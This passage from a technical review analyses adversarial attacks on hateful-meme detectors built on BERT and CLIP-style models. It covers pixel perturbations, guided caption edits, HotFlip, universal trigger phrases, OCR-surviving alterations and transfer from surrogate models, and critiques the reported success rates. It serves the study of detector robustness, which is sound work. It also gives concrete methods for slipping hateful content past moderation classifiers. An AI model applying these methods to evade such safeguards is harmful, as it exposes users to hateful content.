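The other two grid-feature detectors, Concat BERT and MMBT-Grid, combine picture and text in a network, so this arithmetic does not apply to them, but they were just as easy to fool. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that how a detector combines picture and text makes little difference to how vulnerable it is, and the full-access results for grid features support that conclusion.

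Gaussian noise of the same magnitude flipped far fewer memes, 5% to 8%. In the linear example, random changes of 0.1 would move the score by only about 0.02, so they would flip only memes that were already very close to the threshold. The observed rate is higher than this suggests, unless many memes had such scores. Noise can also blur edges and textures that a real detector relies on, which the linear example leaves out.

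### Is 24% a sign of robustness?

The two-step attack flipped the verdicts on three to five times as many memes as noise did, but about three quarters of the correct verdicts stayed correct. On the same assumption as before, the attack would have reduced the average accuracy of the region-feature detectors from 61% to 46%.

Evtimov and colleagues thought that stronger full-access attacks on detectors that use region features probably existed, so they did not conclude from the gap between 98% and 24% that these features protect a detector. They left the search for stronger attacks to future work.

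An attack that used only a region-feature detector's feature extractor flipped the detector's classification of 45% of memes. Anyone with full access to the detector also has its extractor and can run the same attack. The true success rate with full access must therefore be at least 45% for memes like those in the test, where a suitable benign or hateful counterpart is available.

Evtimov and colleagues cite a series of papers in which attackers replaced a component that they could not differentiate with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. Many published defences against adversarial examples failed when attacked this way. Discarding overlapping boxes is a similar obstacle. It makes the right change to the picture harder to find, but gives no reason to think that none exists.

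### Later attacks with full access

Few researchers have repeated the experiment. In the closest attempt, *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) used 250 memes to attack public pretrained copies of a Late Fusion detector and an MMBT detector. They altered the images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also follows the gradient but looks for the smallest change that causes an error rather than working within a fixed limit. It succeeded on 59.11% of memes against Late Fusion and 47.19% against MMBT. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of memes out of 250, so the researchers probably counted only some of the memes, perhaps those the detector had labelled correctly.

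These rates are well below 98%, possibly because of the attack used. In the same researchers' pilot test on Pythia, a model that answers questions about pictures, PGD succeeded on nearly all of 100 samples. In their main experiment, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 79.77% of samples on the same model. It stopped after 500 rounds and counted as a failure if it had not succeeded by then. A longer or better-tuned run might have come closer to the result Evtimov and colleagues obtained with PGD.

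Vishwamitra and colleagues focused more on their own attack, which finds the pixels and words that most affect the combined representation of picture and text, and deletes them until the detector's classification changes. The attack succeeded on 97.25% of memes against Late Fusion, after removing 16.93% of the input on average, and on 83.33% against MMBT, after removing 5.73%.

Vishwamitra and colleagues compare this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which altered 99.86% and 94.92% of the input, and conclude that such attacks make detectors look more robust than they are. But the share of the input altered does not measure how much a meme's meaning changes. Faint noise can touch every pixel and leave the meme as readable as before, while deleting a few words can remove the insult, in which case the detector may be right to change its verdict. The paper reports no check on whether the memes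 kept their meaning, so the 97.25% is not comparable with a flip rate measured under a limit on pixel changes.

Two later studies applied FGSM and PGD to CLIP, the pair of image and text encoders on which many current detectors depend. In *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, CLIP's F1 score on Hateful Memes fell from 75.0 to 64.0 under FGSM and 62.34 under PGD when the images were attacked. The same attacks on the text lowered it slightly further, to 63.55 and 62.29, so the results do not support the paper's conclusion that images are the weaker side of the model. Rashid and Rivas, who tested CLIP on Hateful Memes and on a dataset of suspicious car parts, also report that attacks on the image did the most damage.

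A fall in F1 from 75.0 to 62.34 is small for an attack with full access. If F1 moved roughly in line with accuracy and the attack corrected no earlier mistakes, it flipped only about one in six correct verdicts. *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* gives no perturbation limit, so its figures alone are not enough to tell whether CLIP is robust or the attack was weak. A weak attack is more likely, because Stable Diffusion's safety filter also uses CLIP's image encoder, and Qu and colleagues reduced the filter's robust accuracy to zero.

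## How are captions altered, and how often does that change the verdict?

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't refine a caption through many tiny steps, as PGD does with a picture. PGD can move a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51, but the smallest possible edit to a caption adds, removes or replaces a whole character. The attacker has to find a combination of such edits that changes the verdict.

A caption can usually be altered in too many ways for an attacker to try them all. The caption "love the way you smell today" has 23 letters, and replacing one of them with a different letter gives 575 possible captions. Replacing two gives about 158,000, and replacing three gives about 28 million.

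### Guided beam search

Evtimov and colleagues used beam search, which follows a few promising captions at a time. The permitted edits were inserting emojis or typos, splitting words, swapping letters for decorative versions, and replacing letters with random letters or other symbols. The picture stayed the same throughout. The search has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the caption, each with one small random edit.
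2. Discard any copy whose edit distance from the original caption is above a limit.
3. Run the detector on each remaining copy together with the picture, and rank the copies by how much they reduce the detector's confidence in the correct label.
4. If the detector mislabels a copy, stop and return it. Otherwise, keep the best *k* copies and repeat the process on each of them.

Suppose that a detector gives the skunk meme a probability of 0.70 of being hateful, that *k* is 2 and that the limit is three edits. With invented scores, the search might go as follows:

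| Round | Caption | Probability of "hateful" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | love the way you smell today | 0.70 | |
| 1 | love the way you sm ell today | 0.61 | Keep |
| 1 | lovr the way you smell today | 0.66 | Keep |
| 1 | love the wsy you smell today | 0.69 | Drop |
| 2 | lovr the way you smelk today | 0.52 | Keep |
| 2 | lovr the way you sm ell today | 0.55 | Keep |
| 2 | love the way you sm ell todqy | 0.58 | Drop |
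| 3 | lovr the way you smelk todqy | 0.47 | Labelled harmless, so stop |

The best caption in round 2 comes from the second-best caption in round 1. A search that kept only one caption per round would have missed it.

The search uses the detector's confidence scores but not its weights, so it ignores much of the information available to an attacker with full access. An attacker without access to the detector can rank the copies using a surrogate model instead, but Evtimov and colleagues found that this worked less often.

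### Flip rates for guided and random edits

Evtimov and colleagues compared the guided search with random edits of the same kinds.

| Change to the caption | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Guided search with full access | 25% to 30% |
| Random edits with no distance limit | 25% to 30% |
| Random edits with the same maximum distance as the guided search | 9% to 15% |

Guidance therefore roughly doubled or tripled the effect of edits under the same limit. Still, about 70% of the correct verdicts did not change, whereas PGD on the image overturned 98% of them for detectors with grid features. This gap is odd for detectors that depend mainly on text, and the caption attack was probably just weaker. It picked from random edits to a couple of dozen letters, while PGD adjusted tens of thousands of pixel values in calculated directions. For detectors with region features, where PGD could not work directly,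 the full-access image attack overturned 24% of correct verdicts, which was no better than the caption attack.

Captions with unrestricted edits are unreadable, so they are not adversarial examples. Evtimov and colleagues included them only as a rough upper bound on what caption attacks could achieve.

The flip rate for random edits is not a strict upper bound for guided attacks, because random edits do not push the detector towards a particular label. Suppose a detector labels a meme harmless whenever its caption is meaningless. If it had correctly labelled 160 hateful and 440 harmless clean memes, making their captions meaningless would flip all 160 hateful verdicts and none of the harmless ones, for a flip rate of 27%. That is within the measured range, yet the detector would miss every hateful meme it had caught before. The measured flip rates pool hateful and harmless memes, so they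 don't show whether this happened. A guided attack could exceed 27% in this case by also making harmless memes look hateful.

### HotFlip

Attackers can use gradients to choose changes to text. They can't follow the gradient in small steps, but they can use it to estimate which whole-character change would most increase the classifier's error. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) did this in *HotFlip* for classifiers that process text one character at a time. Evtimov and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that gradient-based approaches are impossible for text because it is discrete.

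Such a classifier receives each character as a list of numbers, with one entry for every symbol in its alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing the symbol *a* with *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

Δ*J* ≈ ∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a

Here *J* is the loss for the true label, which the attacker wants to raise. If the derivative is −0.2 for the "d" in "mood" and +0.7 for a "P" in the same position, replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 0.9. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give the derivatives for every position and symbol. Testing all 575 single-letter replacements in the skunk caption directly would take 575 forward passes.

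The formula gives only an estimate, because a derivative describes small changes and a replacement is a jump from 0 to 1. HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each edit and uses beam search to find edits that work well together. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because each shifts the later characters in the word by one place.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. In a story about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. When errors made with any confidence above 50% counted, it had to change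 an average of 4.18% of characters.

Crowd workers sorted 600 news stories by topic, half of them altered, to test whether people could still understand the text. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. The attack helped preserve the meaning by rejecting any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, so it could not turn "now" into "not". But recognising the topic of a news story is easier than getting the point of a meme, which may depend on a single word.

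HotFlip was far less effective on a classifier that processes whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the replacement word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and fooled a film review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. BERT, the language model inside the detectors that Evtimov and colleagues attacked, splits text into words and parts of words, so its vulnerability could fall anywhere between these two results.

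The attack that Tong and colleagues call HotFlip may differ from the character version of HotFlip. Their printed example contains scrambled words, but it also replaces "means" with "signify" and "fight" with "scrap". The character version does not substitute synonyms.

### Universal triggers

HotFlip computes new edits for every text. A universal trigger is one fixed phrase that pushes a model towards a chosen label when someone adds it to almost any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a phrase *a* that would

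minimise the average of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*a*; *t*)) over many texts *t*,

where *ỹ* is the label that the attacker wants and (*a*; *t*) is the text with the phrase in front. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and adds it to a batch of texts. It then averages the gradient over the batch, uses an estimate like HotFlip's to find better words, and repeats.

For a classifier of film reviews, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%, but longer triggers are easier to notice. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

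An attacker needs full access to some model to find a universal trigger phrase, but afterwards anyone can paste it into a text. The phrase works on a model that nobody has tampered with, unlike the backdoor triggers of Wang and colleagues.

A trigger leaves the original words intact but can still change their meaning. Wallace and colleagues excluded words such as "amazing" from the film review attack, because praise in front of a bad review changes what the review says. They were less strict in another test, where models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. A person might also read "nobody" as a denial, so some of those verdicts may be reasonable. A trigger for memes would need a similar check, since an added word could create or remove an insult.

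### Back-translation

Back-translation rewrites a sentence by translating it into another language and back. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) describes a version for English that goes through Czech and Spanish and keeps several of the most probable results. In Tong and colleagues' example, "the freedom of any individual" becomes "the freedom of everyone".

The translation software doesn't use any information about the classifier under attack, so the attacker makes several paraphrases and hopes that one works. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) took the ten most probable back-translations of each sentence and counted a success if at least one made the classifier change a correct answer. This happened for 20.2% of film review sentences and 20.4% of sentence pairs in a test of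 logical inference.

Some of the paraphrases lost the original meaning. When crowd workers labelled a sample of the successful ones, their labels matched the original for 68.1% of the film reviews and 81.0% of the sentence pairs. Multiplying these figures by the attack's success rates suggests that back-translation produced a valid adversarial example for about 14% of the reviews and 17% of the pairs, with ten attempts at each text. Iyyer and colleagues' own method, which rearranges the grammar of a sentence, changed the verdict on 41.8% of the reviews and 33.8% of the pairs, and 77% to 78% of its paraphrases were judged valid.

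Tong and colleagues do not describe selecting the most damaging paraphrase for each meme, so their back-translation tests how well a detector handles rewording in general, which is easier than handling an attacker's best paraphrase. Back-translation may also distort memes more than film reviews, because puns rarely survive translation into another language and back.

### The string and the pixels

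All of these methods change the text string that a model receives. In a posted meme, however, the caption is part of the picture. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2019) describes the OCR system that Facebook deployed to extract text from the images people upload every day. An attacker who wants a detector to receive "lovr" would have to draw "lovr" on the meme and rely on the OCR software to transcribe the mistake.

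Evtimov and colleagues gave the detector the altered words alongside a picture that still showed the original caption. A posted meme could produce this mismatch only if the OCR software happened to make the same errors. Redrawing the caption to match would change the picture, often by more than the perturbation limit at the edges of the letters, and might shift the detector's image features. The flip rates of 25% to 30% don't account for either effect.

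Some edits change a string's encoding but not its appearance. *When Vision Fails* (2023) gives the example of the zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen. Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a". Control characters can delete or reorder other characters when software displays the text. *When Vision Fails* recommends a simple defence for text models, turning the text into an image and reading it back with OCR. A detector that gets its captions through OCR already has this defence.

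The likely fate of each edit follows from whether it leaves a visible mark and whether OCR software would transcribe that mark faithfully:

| Edit | Likely result after redrawing and OCR |
|---|---|
| Wrong letter or typo | Survives, unless the software corrects spelling |
| Split word | Survives if the gap is wide enough to count as a space |
| Zero-width space or control character | Vanishes |
| Homoglyph | Vanishes if the software expects English letters |
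| Decorative letters | Become ordinary letters, or turn into misreadings |
| Emoji | May disappear or become stray characters, but still alters the picture |
| Universal trigger | Survives if it consists of ordinary words |
| Back-translation | Survives |

The edits most likely to survive OCR are the ones that people can see. The effect of decorative letters is the hardest to predict because it depends on the OCR software. An attacker can also target that software directly by making the drawn caption harder to read, as Aggarwal and colleagues did in some of their tests.

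String attacks apply more directly where users type the text. Evtimov and colleagues mention advertisements and social media posts that combine text with one or more images. If a classifier takes typed text from such a post, no OCR step removes homoglyphs or invisible characters.

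## What can someone do with no access to any model?

Someone who has no access to a detector, its training data or a surrogate model can still open a meme in an image editor, damage it and post it. Like the random noise that flipped 5% to 8% of correct verdicts in the tests by Evtimov and colleagues, this damage isn't computed to mislead a detector. But the attacker doesn't have to limit how much each pixel changes, so the damage can be much heavier. It can also distort the caption in the image, so that the OCR software passes the wrong words to the detector.

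Aggarwal and colleagues carried out the main early study of attackers with no access to any model. They give the attacker "partial knowledge" of the model, which means only knowing that detectors use both words and pixels. The only technical skill they assume is the ability to use the internet.

### Nine alterations

The study covers three detectors. UNITER and VisualBERT are early fusion detectors with region features. The third joins image features from ResNet to text features from the language model RoBERTa and passes the combined list to a small neural network. Aggarwal and colleagues call this late fusion, although it is usually called middle fusion.

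The study tested each detector on Hateful Memes and on two collections of memes from social media. HarMeme contains COVID-19 memes posted in the United States, and the study counts both its "harmful" and "partially harmful" memes as hateful. MAMI contains memes about women, labeled as misogynistic or not.

Google's paid OCR service read the caption from each meme after the alteration. Damaged lettering could therefore change the words that reached the detector, unlike in the experiments by Evtimov and colleagues. The nine alterations were:

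- an added word, "LOVE", in lettering five pixels in size at a random place in the meme;
- blur over the caption;
- speckle over the caption, made of random black and white pixels inside the box where text-finding software locates the words;
- speckle over the whole image, in a light and a heavy version;
- a newsprint effect, which redraws the picture in clusters of dots;
- displaced pixels, also in a light and a heavy version, where each pixel swaps places with another and the picture looks jittery;
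- the added word together with speckle over the whole image.

The added word comes from earlier work on text-only hate speech classifiers, where adding a strongly positive word could often cause errors. Aggarwal and colleagues altered every meme in the test sets, both hateful and harmless, but did not change the training data.

### Losses on three datasets

On average over the nine alterations, each detector's macro-F1 fell by 0.8 to 2.2 on Hateful Memes, 3.0 to 6.0 on MAMI, and 7.4 to 9.9 on HarMeme. The table below instead averages the losses over the three detectors. A negative number means the score rose.

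| Alteration | Hateful Memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Blurred caption | −0.3 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Speckled caption | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Light speckle over the image | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Heavy speckle over the image | 2.9 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| Newsprint | 2.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Light pixel displacement | 1.6 | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Heavy pixel displacement | 4.3 | 6.0 | 27.1 |
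| Added word and speckle | 2.5 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

Heavy displacement on HarMeme did the most damage by far, lowering the individual detectors' scores by between 25.4 and 28.2. The abstract's figure of 10% matches the largest average, so it understates the worst case.

The three detectors all suffered from this alteration, but that is not transfer, because nobody had built it on any one of them.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that attacks on the image were always more severe than attacks on the text. But in their own results on HarMeme, blurring the caption lowered all three detectors' performance more than putting light speckle or newsprint over the whole image did.

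Combining the added word with speckle lowered the RoBERTa and ResNet detector's score on MAMI by 16.5, compared with 6.1 for light speckle alone and 5.1 for heavy speckle alone. This is odd because the added word did almost nothing by itself. Aggarwal and colleagues do not explain the gap or state how much speckle the combination contained.

The detectors had fewer points to lose on Hateful Memes, so their small losses there do not mean they were more robust. They scored only 60.9 to 63.5 on unaltered memes in a balanced test set, where random guessing would score about 50, so on average they were 12.5 points above chance. On MAMI they were about 35 points above chance. The average loss over all nine alterations was about 12% of the margin above chance on both datasets, so by this measure the detectors were equally fragile. On HarMeme the loss was about 32% of the margin.

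It is unclear why HarMeme suffered most. Aggarwal and colleagues report an average "bit depth" of 43.90 for its images, against 9.54 for Hateful Memes and 4.30 for MAMI, and treat this as a measure of resolution. Bit depth normally means the number of bits stored per pixel, which is 24 in most colour image files, so the figures must measure something else or contain an error. If HarMeme's images are sharper, displacing pixels may have destroyed fine detail that the other datasets' images lacked.

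### How reliable are the losses?

The losses that Aggarwal and colleagues report could be points of macro-F1 or shares of the clean score, but their results for detectors with added defences suggest points. For each alteration, they report two further differences:

*x* = undefended score under attack − defended score under attack

*y* = defended score under attack − undefended score on clean memes

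If *x* and *y* are both in points, adding them cancels the defended score, so the sum must be the same for every defence. For a blurred caption on HarMeme, the sum is −11.15 for all three defences. If *x* were a percentage of the attacked score and *y* a percentage of the clean score, the sums would differ by about half a point. Percentages with one shared base would also give equal sums, but points are the simpler explanation.

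Heavy displacement on HarMeme left UNITER with a macro-F1 of 50.9 out of 100, VisualBERT with 47.4, and the RoBERTa and ResNet detector with 48.2. Tossing a coin for each meme in the test set would score about 48.9. This estimate uses the counts that Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) give in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, which are 230 harmless and 124 hateful memes. The test set is therefore 35% hateful, compared with the 26% that Aggarwal and colleagues give for the whole dataset.

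The detectors were not necessarily guessing, though. A detector that caught 15 of the 124 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 15 harmless ones would score 48.5, almost the same as the coin, which would catch about 62 hateful memes and wrongly flag about 115 harmless ones. Someone trying to spread hateful memes would gain far more from an alteration that made the detector flag almost nothing than from one that made it guess, but macro-F1 alone can't show which happened.

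The HarMeme test set has only 354 memes, so small differences on it may be chance. If an alteration changes a tenth of the verdicts and is as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one, accuracy would typically move up or down by about 1.7 points, and macro-F1 should vary by a similar amount. On the other two test sets, which have 1,000 memes each, accuracy would typically move by about 1 point.

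VisualBERT's score on HarMeme rose by 2.9 points with the added word, but this is only weak evidence that the word helped. The other two detectors also improved, by 1.5 and 0.2, but they received the same memes and OCR captions, so their results don't independently confirm the effect. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that detectors sometimes improved under text noise because their training data already contained similar distortions. Chance could explain most of these gains equally well, but it cannot explain losses of 25 to 28 points.

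The heavy alterations are plainly visible, so they are not small in the way a pixel limit requires. Aggarwal and colleagues give no settings for the light and heavy versions, so the losses these cause can't be compared with losses from noise of a known size. Nobody checked whether heavy displacement made some captions hard for people to read. If it did, part of the 27-point loss comes from memes that no longer worked as memes.

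### Misread captions or damaged pictures?

A detector can fail on a damaged meme because the OCR software misreads the caption, the image features change, or both. Noise can stop OCR software from reading text. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested an earlier version of the Google service that Aggarwal and colleagues later used. The service read the text in a clean image correctly. When they randomly set 35% of the colour values to the minimum or maximum, it found no text, although the words were still easy to read.

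They show only one example with text. The test dates from April 2017, so the service may behave differently now. They also raised the noise in steps of five percentage points until the output was wrong, so they had to see the service's output. An attacker with no access has to choose the amount of noise without this feedback.

Applying a noise filter to the same image let the service read the text again. Aggarwal and colleagues did no cleaning of their own because the OCR service already had a preprocessing step. If that step removed isolated black and white pixels, it would explain why speckle on the caption did so little damage, while blur lowered the score on HarMeme by 8.2.

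OCR software can also add words to the caption. In *Detection Masking for Improved OCR on Noisy Documents*, Rotman, Azulai and colleagues (2022) blame erroneous text detections for much of the harm that visual damage does to document OCR. On a speckled meme, the software might mistake a cluster of dots for letters and pass stray characters to the detector along with the real caption.

The opposite may have happened to the added word. Its lettering was five pixels in size, which may be too small for OCR software to read, and in that case the detector never received the word as text. Aggarwal and colleagues report the same results with "CARESS". They expected this because the two words are related in meaning, but the results would also match if the software could read neither word. The test therefore doesn't show that detectors can resist added words. When Wallace and colleagues added three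 words to text that certainly reached the classifier, they ruined its accuracy.

None of the nine alterations separates the effect of OCR errors from that of damage to the image features. Speckle, newsprint and displaced pixels affect the caption as well as the picture. Blurring the caption may also change the image features, because the object detector may place some of its boxes over the lettering. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how many words the OCR software misread under any alteration. Those counts would at least show under which alterations misreading was common.

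They also contradict themselves about the captions in Hateful Memes. They state that they used OCR instead of the text supplied with the datasets, but they also say that OCR introduces no errors in Hateful Memes because annotators recorded the text. If they used the recorded captions for that dataset, blurring or speckling the lettering could not have changed the words. That could explain why the three text alterations caused no average loss on Hateful Memes, but so could OCR software that read the large, clear lettering correctly despite the alterations.

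Kirk and colleagues found that OCR errors lower a detector's score even without an attack. Where Aggarwal and colleagues used OCR, their scores on unaltered memes already include the effect of these errors, so the drops they report measure only the further damage from the alteration.

Kiela and colleagues measured accuracies on Hateful Memes of 62.8% for classifiers given only text and about 53% for those given only images, which gives a rough idea of how much each kind of damage could matter. A detector that could use only the caption might score about as well as the three in this study did on clean memes. One that lost the caption might fall by about ten points. The largest loss on this dataset was 6.65 points, for VisualBERT under heavy displacement, so misread captions are a plausible cause. But damaged image features can do more harm than missing ones, because they can push a detector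 towards the wrong label, as PGD is designed to do.

Two more tests would separate the effect of damaged image features from that of OCR errors. The first would give the detector the altered picture with the caption that OCR software had read from the clean meme, to measure the damage to the image features. The second would give it the clean picture with the caption read from the altered meme, to measure the damage from OCR errors. If the two losses did not add up to the loss from the ordinary attack, the difference would measure how much one kind of damage made the other worse.

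*PP3D* (2025), which describes a detector for manipulative web pages, similarly treats the image and text separately. It attacks the image with PGD and imitates OCR errors by editing the text directly at five levels of severity. These edits show how much a given amount of misreading would harm a detector, but not how much misreading a given amount of blur or speckle would cause. Measuring that requires running OCR software on the damaged images and comparing its output with the original captions.

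## How well does an attack built on one detector work on another?

Evtimov and colleagues computed image perturbations on one meme detector and tested them on another. The perturbations flipped an average of 44% of the second detector's correct verdicts, less than half the 98% rate for attacks with full access to grid-feature detectors. Random noise of the same size flipped only 5% to 8%.

This is transfer in the strict sense. The attacker optimises a perturbation on a surrogate model, then tests it on a different target without having used the target's weights or outputs. For a surrogate *s* and a target *t*, the transfer rate is

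*T*(*s* → *t*) = Σ 1{*f*_t(*x*) = *y* and *f*_t(*x*′_s) ≠ *y*} / Σ 1{*f*_t(*x*) = *y*}

where *x*′_s is the meme altered with the help of the surrogate. It is the flip rate of the target, and it counts every meme that the target labelled correctly when clean, whether or not the altered version fooled the surrogate. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), distinguishes transfer between models trained on the same dataset or parts of it, between different machine learning techniques, and between models that perform different tasks. The 44% is for detectors trained on the same dataset.

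### Two linear detectors

The linear detector from the PGD example can also illustrate what transfer requires. It has 50,000 weights, each +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker with full access, limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, lowers a hateful meme's score by 1.57, from +1.2 to −0.37, which changes the verdict from hateful to not hateful.

Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, whose weights are the same size but do not always have the same sign as the target's. Where the signs agree, the attacker's change lowers the target's score by 0.00003. Where they disagree, it raises the score by the same amount. If the signs agree on a share *q* of the pixel values, the target's score falls by

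(2*q* − 1) × 50,000 × 0.001 × ε

With 60% agreement, 30,000 changes help the attacker and 20,000 hurt. The score falls by only 0.31, to 0.89, so the meme is still labelled hateful. Reversing the label takes just over 88% agreement.

| Pixel values where the signs agree | Target's score, ε = 8/255 | Target's score, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| 60% | +0.89 | +0.20 |
| 75% | +0.42 | −1.30 |
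| 90% | −0.05 | −2.80 |
| 100% | −0.37 | −3.80 |

With a larger perturbation limit, the attack needs less agreement to succeed. At ε = 0.1, just over 62% agreement is enough to reverse this verdict, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. On normalised values, the same limit is too small even with perfect agreement.

The transfer rate also depends on how close the target's scores are to the threshold. With 60% agreement and ε = 0.1, every score moves by 1.0 towards the wrong label. This flips any correctly labelled hateful meme with a probability below 0.73, and any correctly labelled harmless meme with a probability above 0.27. Because the detectors in the experiment separated hateful from harmless memes poorly, many of their correct labels may have been this close to the threshold. A transfer rate of 44% therefore doesn't require the surrogate to closely resemble the target.

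It is not settled why an attack built on one model can also fool another that was trained separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons unknown, but cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that the vulnerability comes from the dataset. On this account, training data contains patterns that help predict the label but that small changes can disrupt, and models with different architectures learn the same patterns. This explanation doesn't fit the Hateful Memes dataset well, because classifiers given only its images did barely better than guessing. Attacks on its images may transfer between detectors mostly because the detectors' image networks started from the same pretrained weights.

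### A surrogate trained on the same memes

For the 44% result, the attacker ran PGD with the same loss as in the full-access attack, on a surrogate trained on the same data as the target. The figure seems to cover the three grid-feature detectors, since Evtimov and colleagues then say that an attacker needs the training data to attack those detectors this successfully.

Caption attacks transferred less well. The attacker ran the same guided beam search, but ranked the altered captions by the surrogate's confidence. This flipped 16% to 19% of correct verdicts, compared with 25% to 30% when the target guided the search and 9% to 15% for random edits with the same maximum distance. The surrogate-guided and random ranges are only one percentage point apart, though Evtimov and colleagues call the surrogate-guided attack much more powerful than random edits.

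At the midpoints of these ranges, caption edits guided by the target detector succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than random edits, and edits guided by a surrogate about 5 points more often. For images, changes guided by the target succeeded about 91 points more often than noise, and changes guided by a surrogate about 37 points more often. Guidance from a surrogate therefore gave roughly a third of the benefit of guidance from the target for captions, and two fifths for images.

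The weaker result may be partly due to when the search stops. Beam search returns a caption as soon as it causes an error, and an attacker who cannot query the target presumably has to check for errors on the surrogate. The caption may therefore only just cross the surrogate's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the meme's probability of being hateful is 0.47 on the surrogate but 0.55 on the target, the attack fails on the target. PGD usually continues for a fixed number of steps, which can push the surrogate's score well past the threshold and leave some margin for differences between the models.

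The paper's abstract compares error rates of 45% for image attacks and 30% for caption attacks. This understates the gap, because the image figure is for an attacker with partial access and the caption figure is for one with full access. For an attacker who has only the training data, the rates are 44% for image attacks and 16% to 19% for caption attacks.

### A public feature extractor

An attacker who downloads the public copy of Faster R-CNN can compute a perturbation on the same extractor that a region-feature detector uses. The model used for the attack is then part of the target, so strictly speaking this is not transfer from one detector to another.

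The attack moves the features of a meme's image towards those of its counterpart, a meme with the same caption and the opposite label, such as the roses meme for the skunk meme. The loss is

*L*(*v*′) = ‖*g*(*v*′) − *g*(*u*)‖

where *u* is the counterpart's image and *g* is the feature map from which Faster R-CNN computes its boxes and their features. If the two maps matched exactly, everything computed from them would match too. The same loss works in the other direction, to make a harmless meme look hateful.

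Evtimov and colleagues report that the extractor attack flipped 45% of correct verdicts. Their two-step full-access attack on the same type of detector flipped only 24%, probably because it was a poorer method. Its target was a feature vector that perhaps no picture within the limit could produce, whereas the extractor attack's target is the features of a real picture. The extractor attack also works on the feature map, before Faster R-CNN chooses any boxes, so its gradient is available throughout.

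The two rates may also cover different memes. The extractor attack needs a counterpart with the same caption, and some memes in the dataset, such as the unrelated harmless ones, have none. If the 45% was calculated without those memes, the attack's success rate across all correct verdicts would be lower.

Even a perfect copy of the features would not always change the detector's label. If the altered skunk image had exactly the features of the roses, the detector would give it the same label as the roses meme. A detector that relies on the caption and labels both memes hateful would still label the altered one hateful. With perfect copies, the attack's success rate would therefore equal the share of correctly labelled memes whose counterparts the detector also labels correctly. For a detector that is 60% accurate on memes with counterparts, this share can be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

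The measured 45% is near the bottom of that range, so the detectors' mistakes may have limited the attack as much as imperfect copying did. The same attack might succeed more often against a more accurate detector that still used the public extractor.

How closely an attacker can copy another picture's features also depends on the extractor. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tried this on the image encoders of four vision-language models, using 1,000 random pairs of photographs. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one model gave the altered photograph a description that fitted its partner in 1.6% of cases, and another did so in 47.1%. When they only pushed the features away from the original's, the description changed in at least 95.7% of cases for every model. They tested each perturbation on the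 model whose encoder they had used, so these are not transfer rates.

Evtimov and colleagues conclude that detectors with region features are more at risk in practice, because anyone can download the exact component these detectors use. Their argument depends on this access, since the success rates are almost the same (44% and 45%). But the extractor attack needs a counterpart image, which makes it harder to use on a new meme.

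### Five public image classifiers

An attacker with neither the extractor nor the training data can still use public image classifiers. Evtimov and colleagues used five of them, ResNet-152, ResNeXt-50, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet, and averaged their losses. The attacker looks for an altered image that will

minimise (1/5) Σ_i *L*_i(*v*′), subject to |*v*′_j − *v*_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value *j*.

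They tried two versions of the loss:

- *L*_i(*v*′) = −‖*h*_i(*v*) − *h*_i(*v*′)‖, which pushes the features away from those of the original image *v*
- *L*_i(*v*′) = ‖*h*_i(*v*′) − *h*_i(*u*)‖, which pulls them towards those of the counterpart's image *u*

Here *h*_i is the last convolutional feature map of classifier *i*. The attack flipped 12% to 17% of correct verdicts, around twice the rate for noise, and the rates were about the same for both types of detector.

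The linear example shows why averaging can help. Suppose five surrogates each agree with the target on 60% of pixel values, and their disagreements are independent. If the attacker moves each pixel in the direction indicated by most of the surrogates, the agreement rises to 68%. At ε = 0.1, the target's score then falls by 1.8 instead of 1.0, which is enough to reverse its classification.

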